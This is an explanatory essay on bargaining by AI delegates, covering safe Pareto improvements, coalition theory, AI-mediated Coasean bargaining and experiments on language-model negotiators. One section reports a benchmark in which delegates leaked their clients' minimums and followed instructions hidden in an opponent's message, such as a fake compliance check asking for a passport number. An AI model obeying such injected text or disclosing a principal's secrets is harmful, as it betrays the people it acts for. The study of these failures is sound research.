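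The guarantee becomes valuable when fighting is worse than surrender. If each side lost 150 units in the fight instead of 15, the government could expect −90 and the company −110, so a guarantee of 0 would be a great improvement. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, parties that meet the theorem's assumptions will avoid annihilation. The theorem can't guarantee more than the minimum, because each party may believe that the other will accept the outcome it doesn't want after a clash, and therefore refuse to give the other side anything better than the minimum.

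### Why compare with the default?

Showing that a change improves on the default doesn't show that a party should adopt it. The agenda credits Oesterheld with pointing this out. In the dispute over the desert, Aliceland does better with the new instructions than if both commissions played the original game. But it might do better still by ordering its commission to demand the desert whatever happens, an option that the comparison with the default leaves out.

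One response is to look for changes that help no matter what the parties would otherwise have done, even if they would have given such an order. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this, since any program can serve as the original instructions. But a party still has to prefer the changed program before it knows what the other side has chosen, so DiGiovanni and colleagues need their assumptions about beliefs.

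Another response is for a party to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what else to commit to. Suppose B acquires the goal of protecting the file before it decides how firmly to resist threats. B then has something to lose when it makes that decision. If the company instead fixes B's demands first, knowing that future threats will be aimed only at a worthless file, the company has nothing at stake and may set the demands too high. A would then have good reason to ignore the file and threaten the company directly.

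### Commitments made too early

A delegate that has irrevocably committed to fight anyone who refuses its demand can't renegotiate later. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but worries that they or their developers might rule out the option by mistake.

The developers might do so for good reasons. To keep an AI system aligned, they could forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and claims that this would add very little risk of misalignment. I am less sure, because the system itself would have to judge whether the exception applied.

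The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It has found that models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. It also warns that training models to avoid irreversible commitments could backfire, for instance by making them delay a commitment that a safe Pareto improvement requires. If one side has to adopt its surrogate goal before anyone makes a demand, a delegate that waits too long loses the option, as does one that commits too soon.

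## More than two parties: coalitions, outsiders and unequal power

When only delegates A (for the government) and B (for the company) are bargaining, there is no deal unless both agree. If delegate C, which acts for a citizens' group, joins them, two of the three may be able to make a deal and leave the other out. The modeller then has to work out what each possible group could get, as well as what each party could get alone.

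### A coalition's worth, the core and the Shapley value

A coalition is a group of parties that make a deal among themselves. Its worth is the total its members can get without anybody else's help. A single number is enough to describe this worth if the members can give each other something they all value equally, such as units of capacity.

The core is the set of divisions that share out everything available and give every coalition at least its worth, which is what it can get by itself. For example, if A and B can get 80 by themselves, a division that gives them only 75 between them is not in the core, because both could do better by leaving.

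The Shapley value is a single division based on what each party contributes. If the parties join a coalition one at a time and each receives the amount by which it raises the coalition's worth, a party's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders of joining. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

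Now suppose that any two of the three delegates can decide how to divide 100 units. Each pair can secure 100 units for itself, so a division in the core would have to give every pair at least 100. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each delegate twice, so the division would require at least 150 units. Only 100 are available, so the core is empty. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, and so on.

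Suppose instead that any deal requires A and either B or C. A and B together are worth 100, so C must get nothing in the core. B must get nothing either, because A and C are also worth 100. The core therefore gives A all 100 units. If B held out for 10, A could give C 1 unit and keep 99.

To find the Shapley values, we can list the six orders in which the delegates could join, as Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, does for the first example. The whole 100 goes to the delegate whose arrival makes a deal possible:

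| Order | Any two can decide | A and one other must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

In the first example, each delegate gets the 100 in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of a third. In the second, A gets it in four orders, so the government's value is two-thirds and the other two have values of a sixth each.

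### What the two numbers predict

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core as a prediction of what happens when parties can freely regroup, and the Shapley value mainly as a standard for rewarding contributions. In the second example, the core describes what happens if B and C keep underbidding each other. If B and C could bind themselves to deal with A only as a pair, an equal split between A and the pair would give A 50 and B and C 25 each. But A could tempt B away by offering 30, so the alliance needs a commitment that neither B nor C can break.

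The core can also depend on tiny differences in the number of players on each side. *Cooperative Game Theory* (Narahari, 2012) describes a market with 1,000,000 left gloves and 1,000,001 right gloves, each with a different owner, where only pairs have any value. In the core, the owners of left gloves get all of the value. With two more left gloves, the owners of right gloves would get it all instead.

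Small costs of regrouping make the prediction much less extreme. In the glove market, if regrouping costs each person just over half a millionth of a pair's value, any split between the two sides is stable. In the second example, if regrouping costs each member 5 units, B and C can each keep up to 10. Delegates that can regroup at almost no cost would make the extreme result more likely.

We can't predict what the parties will do just from knowing that the core is empty. Narahari notes that they may stick to a division outside the core because a contract binds them or because they fear what later negotiations would bring. For example, if any two delegates can decide and each has a third of the units, A could leave to share 50/50 with B. But C might then offer B more, leaving A's principal, the government, with nothing. The Shapley value doesn't predict the result of a single negotiation either.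 If a random pair forms each time and splits the units equally, each party gets its Shapley value of a third on average, but each negotiation ends with 50, 50 and 0.

Both calculations also assume that the parties do best when they all cooperate. This may not hold if a larger group is harder to coordinate. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models AI agents that care only about who belongs to their own coalition, and gives an example where a coalition of everyone is worth less per member than a smaller one. In such cases, a modeller has to predict which coalitions will form before asking how they will divide their gains.

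### A third party that can tip a fight

In the original dispute, A and B can share 100 units or fight. Suppose C has no claim to the capacity but can help either side, for example by testifying in court. Its help raises that side's chance of winning by 0.2 and leaves the citizens' group 5 units worse off.

- A and C together expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 − 5 = 60 from fighting B.
- B and C together expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 − 5 = 40 from fighting A.
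- A and B can share all 100 units without C.

The only division in the core is 60 for A, 40 for B and nothing for C. Without C, the government could have got anything from 45 to 75. But if C loses nothing by helping, the first two coalitions are worth 65 and 45, which add up to 110, so the core is empty. Whatever A and B agree on, C can offer one of them a better deal by joining it in a fight.

The Shapley value depends on what C does when A and B fight each other. If helping costs 5 and C stays out, B expects 25 from fighting alone, and the Shapley values are 57.5, 37.5 and 5. If C sides against whichever party is alone, B expects only 5, and the values are 54.2, 34.2 and 11.7. Serrano says that the basic model ignores such effects of outsiders on a coalition, but they may determine the result in a model of conflict.

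### Deals that harm people outside them

A deal can be a Pareto improvement for a government and a company while harming the citizens who live near their computing cluster. Suppose running the cluster at full power is worth 100 to the government and the company together, but the noise harms the citizens by the equivalent of 20. Running it at reduced power is worth 90 and harms the citizens by 5. The total value for all three is therefore 80 at full power and 85 at reduced power.

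| The citizens' position | Power | Government and company | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate | full | 100 | −20 |
| A delegate, but no right to quiet | reduced | 102.5 | −17.5 |
| A right to full compensation | reduced | 85 | 0 |

In the second row, C pays the other two 12.5 to reduce the power, a payment that splits the gain of 5 equally. Representation makes the result efficient, but the citizens are still much worse off than they would be with a right to compensation. Paying people not to cause harm also gives them a reason to threaten more of it.

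Some people affected by a deal will have no delegate, including those who aren't yet born. They can't influence the deal themselves, so a model can predict it correctly without them unless a principal cares about them, the law forbids harming them, or somebody appoints a delegate to speak for them. Anyone judging the deal should still count their losses.

### Coasean bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute by private contract. In practice, it often costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes that personal AI delegates could remove most of these costs. The delegate for a family whose child has asthma would charge diesel trucks a high price to enter the street, and each truck's delegate would pay or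 choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the delegates would waive their charges.

*The Coasean Singularity* also predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs. This idea is the basis of Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

In one of Krier's examples, a developer must pay every homeowner in a neighbourhood to accept an ugly building. Suppose the building is worth 500 units to the developer and there are 100 homeowners. Each has a 90% chance of minding it slightly, a harm of 1 unit, and a 10% chance of minding it a lot, a harm of 10. The total expected harm is 190, so the building should produce a net gain of about 310.

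Even if everyone knows these figures, each homeowner can hold out for more. If all 101 parties share the gain equally, the developer gets about 3 units, which may not pay for the plans. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software makes the developer a single offer. If the club and the developer split the gain equally, the developer gets 155 units.

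Krier also claims that members of the club do best to state their true minimum, because overstating it might prevent a deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. But if every member has to accept that price, it must be at least as high as the highest minimum, so the member with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating. Fixing the price in advance removes this incentive, but the price may then be too low for some members. At 2 units each, all 100 homeowners accept only if none of them minds a lot, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. A price of 10 each would satisfy everyone but cost the developer 1,000. Faster delegates don't help, because the obstacle is private information, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

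As a further safeguard, Krier suggests an annual tax on the price each owner claims. With a 1% tax, an owner who doesn't expect exaggerating to make the deal fail still gains by it if the chance of collecting the higher price that year is above 1%. The tax also falls on owners who claim a high price honestly because they object strongly.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that don't require anyone to disclose private information. Each party pays or receives the gap between its own action and the market average, multiplied by a price tied to a publicly observable outcome. For example, if three firms emit 10, 20 and 30 units and the price turns out to be 2, the firm that emits 30 pays 20 and the firm that emits 10 receives 20. This suits pollution better than an ugly building, because there may be no agreed way to measure the harm the building does.

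Even with full information and free bargaining, three parties may fail to find a stable deal. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, discusses Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen's example of two factories and a group of residents. The residents' utility is 40 without pollution, 36 if only the first factory runs, 31 if only the second runs, and 24 if both do. (Robson's text swaps the harm from the two factories, but these figures are the ones consistent with the coalition values.) The factories earn 3 and 8 separately, or 15 together if they merge.

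Closing both factories gives the highest total, 40. But if the factories have the right to pollute, they are worth 15 as a pair, the first factory and the residents are worth 31, and the second factory and the residents are worth 36. These values add up to 82, and each party is in two of the pairs, so a stable division would need half of that, 41, which is one more than the total available. If the merged factories earned only 12, it would be stable to give 4 to the first factory, 8 to the second and 28 to the residents.

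Robson calculates that the core exists in five out of six three-party games if all payoffs are equally likely, though real disputes may not follow that distribution. Robson also proves that transaction costs can always make an unstable agreement stable if they are high enough on two-party deals. In the factory example, a fee of two-thirds of a unit on each two-party deal would be enough. If AI makes transaction costs equally low for every deal, as Krier hopes, it could therefore remove a source of stability.

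Legal rights also change the result. If the factories need the residents' permission, the only division in the core gives the residents all 40. Wealth can matter too. Suppose the family with the asthmatic child would demand $50 to accept a truck but can afford only $5 to keep it away, and the truck saves $20 by using the street. The truck will take another route if the family has a right to clean air, but will use the street if it has a right to pass.

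Krier accepts that the choice of starting rights determines who ends up richer, and leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics. Krier suggests vouchers for people who can't afford a delegate, and equal votes instead of payments on some community decisions. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objects that a world of contracts may still favour those with better agents. Vouchers would only solve this problem if they paid for delegates of similar quality.

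Some harms should not be given a price. Krier says the state must prevent people from releasing pathogens, and its courts must enforce the contracts. Because the proposal depends on a state, it is much more convincing for neighbours than for governments in an arms race.

### The firm that supplies the delegate

A provider can supply a perfectly loyal delegate and still want a large share of what the delegate earns. Suppose the government and the company can avoid their fight only by using one firm's negotiation system. All three parties are then needed to produce the surplus of 30, so the Shapley value gives each of them 10 on top of its fallback. The government gets 55, the company 35 and the provider 10. If a second firm offers an equally good system, the Shapley value gives each provider 2.5, while the core gives them nothing.

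In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study who should decide whether an AI agent may act through a user's account on a platform, for example to shop or send messages. The three parties in their model are the user, the agent's provider and the platform.

A user, an agent provider and a platform first invest in making their arrangement work, then divide the gains by the Shapley value. Suppose none of them produces anything alone, all three together produce 100, the user and platform produce 60 without the agent, and the provider and platform produce 30 without this user. Control affects how much the user and provider can produce without the platform's consent. They produce nothing if the platform can block the agent, but 25 if the user has a right to delegate.

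| Who controls delegation | User | Provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 33.3 | 18.3 | 48.3 |
| User | 37.5 | 22.5 | 40 |

The user and the provider each gain a sixth of the 25 they can now produce together, and the platform loses a third of that 25. They benefit even if they stay on the platform, because a better fallback improves their terms.

Control also affects investment. If the platform can block an agent after its provider has paid to adapt it, the provider expects to lose some of the return and invests less. User control reduces this problem, but the provider then has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification, under which a platform may refuse an agent only if it fails a safety standard.

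In their illustrative simulation, welfare falls 19.5% short of the best possible result under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% with certification. They chose the parameters to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real market. The best standard also requires more investment than the provider would choose alone, so it might need a subsidy or another incentive.

Outsiders again have no say in the bargain and get no share of its value. An agent that reads a user's messages also sees what other people wrote, which can harm them. Zhang and Xu subtract this harm from the value of full cooperation, as if the three parties had to bear it. Unless the law makes the parties pay for the harm, this overstates their reason to be careful.

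### Fixed institutions and free coalitions

Changing the voting rule can stop the endless regrouping, because it changes which coalitions can win. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Core*, consider four political parties that divide $100 million. Under the first voting rule, the largest party can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win without it. The core is empty. If the rule instead requires an 80% majority, no coalition can win without the two largest parties. The core then contains every division that gives all the money to those two. These divisions are stable, but the small parties get nothing.

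If everyone must agree, no coalition can exclude anybody, but each party can hold out. In the developer's problem, if only 80 of the 100 homeowners need to accept 2 units each for the building to go ahead, the chance of approval rises from 1 in 38,000 to about 99.9%. On average, the ten or so homeowners who mind a lot lose 8 units each, and the developer gains 300. The gain depends on letting the majority impose a loss, so a fair version of the rule would need some way to identify and compensate those homeowners.

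A treaty can stabilise a division by penalising members who leave. If any two delegates can decide and all three have agreed on equal shares, two defectors could gain 16.7 units each. A penalty of 17 units each would outweigh that gain. Robson attributes the general idea of using penalty clauses to Bernholz. The delegates have to sign the treaty before making side deals, because two who have already committed to each other have no reason to sign it.

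Arbitrators could use the Shapley value, but the parties may not want them to. When A needs either B or C, A can expect 100 if B and C compete and 50 if they unite. It prefers its Shapley value of 66.7 only if it thinks the chance that they will unite is above two-thirds. B and C prefer theirs only if they think that chance is below two-thirds. If all three agree on the chance and free coalition-building causes no losses, they can't all gain from arbitration. They can if free coalition-building wastes enough time or leads to fights.

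A modeller can treat a voting rule or a penalty as fixed if a marketplace operator enforces it. Among governments, a strong coalition may be able to rewrite the rules, so the model should include that move and what the coalition would give up to make it.

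## Checking a model against how AI systems negotiate today

So far, the predictions for delegates A and B have come only from calculation. Language models now bargain well enough that we can test such predictions on them, at least in games with small stakes and clear rules.

### How to test a bargaining model

A test takes four steps:

1. Fix the payoffs. Tell each delegate exactly what every outcome is worth to its principal.
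2. Derive a benchmark. Work out what the model predicts for those payoffs.
3. Change one assumption, such as a party's patience, and keep everything else the same.
4. Measure how much surplus the delegates create, how they divide it and how often they fail to agree.

Suppose A and B are equally impatient, either can start the fight after refusing an offer, and the talks never collapse by accident. The theory of alternating offers then predicts a 50/50 split, and predicts that lowering the government's fallback from 45 to 35 will change nothing. An experimenter could test this by running 500 negotiations with each fallback. If the government's average share fell from 60 to 55, the delegates would be splitting the surplus equally. That simpler model would then predict their behavior better, even though it is the wrong one for rational bargainers under this protocol.

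The three measurements have to stay separate because different outcomes can produce the same average. If the government gets 57 units on average, the delegates may always settle on 57/43, or they may settle on 60/40 in 80% of cases and fight in the rest, which wastes 6 units on average.

Two benchmarks are common. One is the highest surplus that fully informed parties could reach. It is easy to compute, but parties with private information often can't reach it, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a buyer and a seller. The other is an equilibrium, which accounts for the missing information but is much harder to calculate.

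### Best replies

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses an equilibrium as its benchmark. In its game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they don't agree. Each round of delay reduces their payoffs by discount factors that both know.

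The study ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts contained the payoff formulas but not the equilibrium strategy. In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| | Equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of the best possible surplus, ignoring delay | 100% | 95.4% |
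| Share of the best possible surplus, counting delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |

The models found good deals, but slowly. How much the delay matters depends on how much value the parties actually lose with each round. Language models exchange offers in seconds, so the study treats its discount factors, some as low as 0.4, as a stress test rather than an estimate of actual losses from delay.

The final deals were nearly efficient, but the models didn't follow the equilibrium in reaching them. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand will accept, to learn which type it faces. The models' opening offers instead averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended that demand was low, as the theory predicts, but they did so least often when they were impatient, which is when they have the most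 reason to in equilibrium.

The weakest models also made mistakes that no equilibrium allows. The prompts told both sides to reject any deal that would lose money, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of those by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B still ended in one. These were the only two models in the study that don't reason step by step before answering. The three strongest models never made a money-losing deal with copies of themselves, and made only three in 1,440 negotiations with one another. A modeller can therefore assume that a strong current model will almost always respect its principal's minimum in a simple, fully specified game, but not that it will choose its offers as a rational player would.

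### Patience

According to the theory, the more patient side gets the larger share. The models' results moved in the predicted direction, but not nearly as far:

| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

All nine models moved the division towards equal shares. The formula for patience will therefore probably overstate the patient side's advantage when applied to today's systems.

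Four features of the experiment together explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. The study's statement that patience explains 90% of the variation refers only to this explained part. Patience predicts the buyer's average share over many negotiations much better than the share in any one of them, which it predicts poorly.

A principal can also tell its delegate to act more or less patient than the principal is, which is a form of strategic delegation. In this study, the other side could see the instruction. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers when the instruction matched it. But five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt described them as less patient, although in the standard theory a party gains by being more patient. Part of the reason may be that impatient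 buyers settled sooner. The size of the gain is probably exaggerated, because the study used the same negotiations to pick the best instruction and to measure its benefit.

### Equal totals with different behaviour

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same three-player game. Each player starts with ten chips of each of two to four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Chips of other colours are worth between $0.10 and $1.00, and each player knows only their own values. The players take turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two accept or decline, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player keeps whatever value they have gained.

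The researchers had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and to groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the others might have, crosses out those that conflict with the others' decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The benchmark was the largest total gain fully informed players could reach without leaving anyone worse off.

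The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of this maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o were close to each other, between 54% and 69%, so GPT-4o could replace a human trader if only the total mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42% to 45%.

People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, which left little for themselves. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

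The total surplus doesn't show how the players divide it. Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20, another values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. Moving ten blue chips to the second player creates $7 of surplus, whether the second player gives five green chips for them or eight. The first player gains $0.50 if the second gives five and $2 if the second gives eight.

A generous player loses little in a group where everyone is generous, because it also receives good offers. Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so they didn't measure how much a generous language model would lose to a Bayesian agent. For the same reason, the Bayesian agents' success is weak evidence of how they would do against people. The agents assume that everyone accepts any trade with an immediate gain, which was true because they played only against their own kind.

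### When one delegate is stronger

The Nash solution treats the parties as equally good at bargaining. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic tested what happens when their skill differs. Alongside the market whose deals counted, it ran three others with the same 69 employees and goods. In two, each employee was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

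For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. People with Opus also made about two more deals each. Yet both groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically. Of the 28 employees who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal may therefore not know that its delegate is weaker. This matters for bargaining models in which principals choose their delegates, since those models usually assume that principals can judge the results.

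*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found a similar advantage for the stronger of two OpenAI models. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65% of the surplus. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept about 48%. Averaged over both roles, the stronger model got 58.5%. If A had the same advantage over B, the government would get 17.6 of the surplus of 30, and the deal would be about 62.6/37.4 instead of 60/40. Between the two OpenAI models, unequal strength changed how the surplus was divided but didn't reduce the total.

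General ability was a poor guide when the models came from different companies. The table shows how much of the surplus the buyer got when each company's strongest model in the study faced the others or a copy of itself:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

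The study concludes that a model's bargaining strength depends on its counterpart, and it describes Gemini as the strongest in matches between companies. The table can be read more simply. Whichever model it faces, Qwen3-Max gets the most as a buyer and keeps the least as a seller. Gemini's average as a buyer looks better only because it includes games against Qwen, the weakest seller. On this reading, a modeller needs two bargaining weights for each model, one for buying and one for selling. Three companies are too few to show how common such profiles are.

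### Do instructions matter?

The evidence on how much instructions affect results seems to conflict. In *Project Deal*, some employees asked their agents to negotiate hard and others asked them to be friendly. Items from the tough sellers went for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, and tough buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later trial in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

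A much larger competition points the other way. Vaccaro and colleagues collected prompts from 286 people and ran 182,812 negotiations between the resulting agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the strategy in the prompt was one of the main factors in the competition's results, and that warm language helped.

These results may be compatible. An instruction to "negotiate hard" leaves the interpretation to the model, while an asking price or a discount factor changes the numbers it works with. A contestant who wants to win also has more reason to write a detailed strategy. The effect of wording also depends on the model. When *When LLM Agents Negotiate* removed conversation and allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, but GPT-5.2's didn't change detectably. A modeller should therefore represent an instruction by what it changes, such as a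 minimum or an opening demand, rather than its tone.

### Secrecy and loyalty

The theory of private information assumes that a delegate reveals a secret only when doing so serves its principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this assumption with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Its 1,764 scenarios cover everyday negotiations such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. Each gives the delegate a minimum it must not go below and private facts to protect. Some also include documents it may share only with permission.

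The other side is a script, so every delegate faces the same opponent. If a delegate reveals its principal's minimum, the script offers that amount and never more. Liu measured the effect with a simple rule-based negotiator, which normally obtained 70% of the surplus available to a delegate that keeps to its duties. After Liu added a single sentence stating the minimum, it obtained nothing. Two language models required to include such a sentence lost 30 and 32 percentage points in comparable cases.

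Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios each. They reached the right outcome without breaching a duty in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for the rule-based negotiator. They revealed their client's minimum in 2% to 80% of cases. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, rarely did so. In one case where the delegate did reveal it, an internet provider had offered a credit of $140. The delegate asked for $165 but added that its client would complain if she got less than $145, which was her true minimum, and she received $145.

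All but one of the AI models revealed the minimum more often than they accepted a deal below it. Keeping to a limit and keeping it secret are therefore separate abilities, and a model of the negotiation should treat them separately. Counting deals would not show breaches of duty, which occurred in 48% of all agreements.

Some breaches came from manipulation by the other side. When the script's message contained a hidden instruction, such as a fake compliance check asking for a passport number, the models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases. A game in which messages only convey information leaves out this kind of move.

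The benchmark doesn't measure how much a disclosure hurts a principal in practice. Liu designed the script to exploit every disclosure, and cites evidence that current language models often fail to do so. But the benchmark counts only explicit disclosures, and a careful opponent might also infer the minimum from a series of offers. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning and didn't test any of the strongest commercial models.

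Preventing disclosure can also make agreement less likely. Liu gave one model instructions from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, the study of disloyal agents mentioned at the beginning. The model breached its duties less often, but its rate of agreement fell from 59% to 26%.

A delegate can also fail because it doesn't know what its principal wants. In *Project Swap*, each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in books, and then ranked ten books. The agent's ranking matched the participant's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for a random guess. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to this missing information, not to bad trading by the agents. The two-delegate case avoids the problem by assuming that A knows exactly what the government values. Without that assumption, a perfectly loyal A could still trade away the wrong issue in a deal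 over several issues.

### Principals who stay involved

*Choose Your Agent* used the chip game to test a different assumption, that principals leave the bargaining to their delegates. Its 243 participants played three games each in groups of three. In one game, an AI adviser recommended each move. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, players could hand their turn to an AI delegate but could not veto its move. The adviser, coach and delegate all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players were always free not to use them.

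In the study by Qian and colleagues, groups of people without AI achieved about 54% of the maximum. Groups with access to a delegate scored 8.4 percentage points higher, those with a coach 2.6 points higher and those with an adviser 0.6 points higher. Qian and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but it isn't significant after their own correction for making three comparisons (the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so access to AI wasn't randomly assigned.

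According to the paper, people weakened the adviser's proposals. In those games, accepted trades that began with AI help created $3.20 for the two traders together, compared with $2.68 for trades that people proposed themselves. Players often ignored or changed the recommendations, so fewer of the better offers reached the other players. A simpler reason may also be that players had less time to consider the advice, because the AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer.

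A modeller who includes a human with a right of approval should not assume that this person accepts every improvement. Even loyal and capable delegates can't produce the predicted deals if their principals overrule them. Between 28% and 38% of participants, depending on the kind of help, never used the AI to make a proposal.

The two chip-game studies also show how much a model's performance depends on the set-up. Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't reliably propose valid trades. In *Choose Your Agent*, the same model outperformed people when it had different prompts, a fixed answer format and automatic retries. A failed test may therefore reflect the software around a model more than the model itself.

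### What the tests leave out

The stakes in these studies were small. Participants in the chip games earned a few dollars in bonuses, and the employees in *Project Deal* had $100 each. In the other studies, the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. A language model might bargain differently if it believed a war depended on the result.

All the deals were also enforceable. The software carried out each swap of chips, and Anthropic's employees had agreed to hand over their goods. Nobody could take the goods by force, attack before the talks had finished or break a deal after becoming stronger. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the commitment problems that Powell describes.

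The delegates also could not bind themselves. A seller that called an offer final could still make a better one in the next round. The 98.9% agreement rate in the supply-chain game is weak evidence against the worry that capable delegates will lock in incompatible demands, because both sides got nothing without a deal, either could back down at any time, and neither could prove that it wouldn't.

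An experiment could add this power. Delegates A and B could play the earlier demand game, in which each locks in a high or a low demand. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they clash in 26% of games. If 1,000 pairs of delegates clashed 400 times, this equilibrium would be a bad model of them, and so would the two equilibria in which they never clash. The experimenter could then ask each delegate beforehand how likely it thought a high demand from the other side was. If the delegates' choices fitted these estimates, the model based on beliefs would pass a test that the equilibrium had failed. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's planned tests of whether models recommend irreversible commitments are a step in this direction.)

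Running more negotiations doesn't make up for testing only a few models. Repeating a match between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro 240 times gives a precise result for that pair, but the result may not hold for other models. Results also go out of date quickly. *Project Deal* took place in December 2025, and by the time Anthropic published it in April 2026, Opus 4.5 was no longer the company's frontier model.

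### What could carry over to more capable delegates

The findings that depend on mistakes are the least likely to last. A fully aligned and highly capable delegate wouldn't accept a loss that its principal had forbidden, obey a fake compliance check or reveal a minimum for no reason. The particular profiles of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max will disappear with those models.

A minimum will still be worth keeping secret, however clever the delegate is, because an opponent that learns it and can make a final offer will exploit it. A more capable delegate could ask better questions than Claude did in five minutes, but it would still have to ask for information that the principal has never given. As long as people can overrule their delegates, a model also has to include what those people will do.

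It is harder to predict whether the stronger delegate will keep its advantage. If all delegates come close to perfect play, differences in skill may stop mattering. But a government may always be able to pay for a better system than a company can, or for more time to think. The experiments compare models that are all far from perfect, so they don't show whether the advantage disappears as models approach perfect play.

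The tendency towards equal shares might not last either. A delegate that always does what its principal would endorse should use its full advantage in patience to get a larger share, unless the principal cares about fairness or the other side would refuse an unequal deal. If today's models share more equally than the standard theory predicts because they learned to from human text, better alignment with a selfish principal would make their deals less equal and the theory more accurate.
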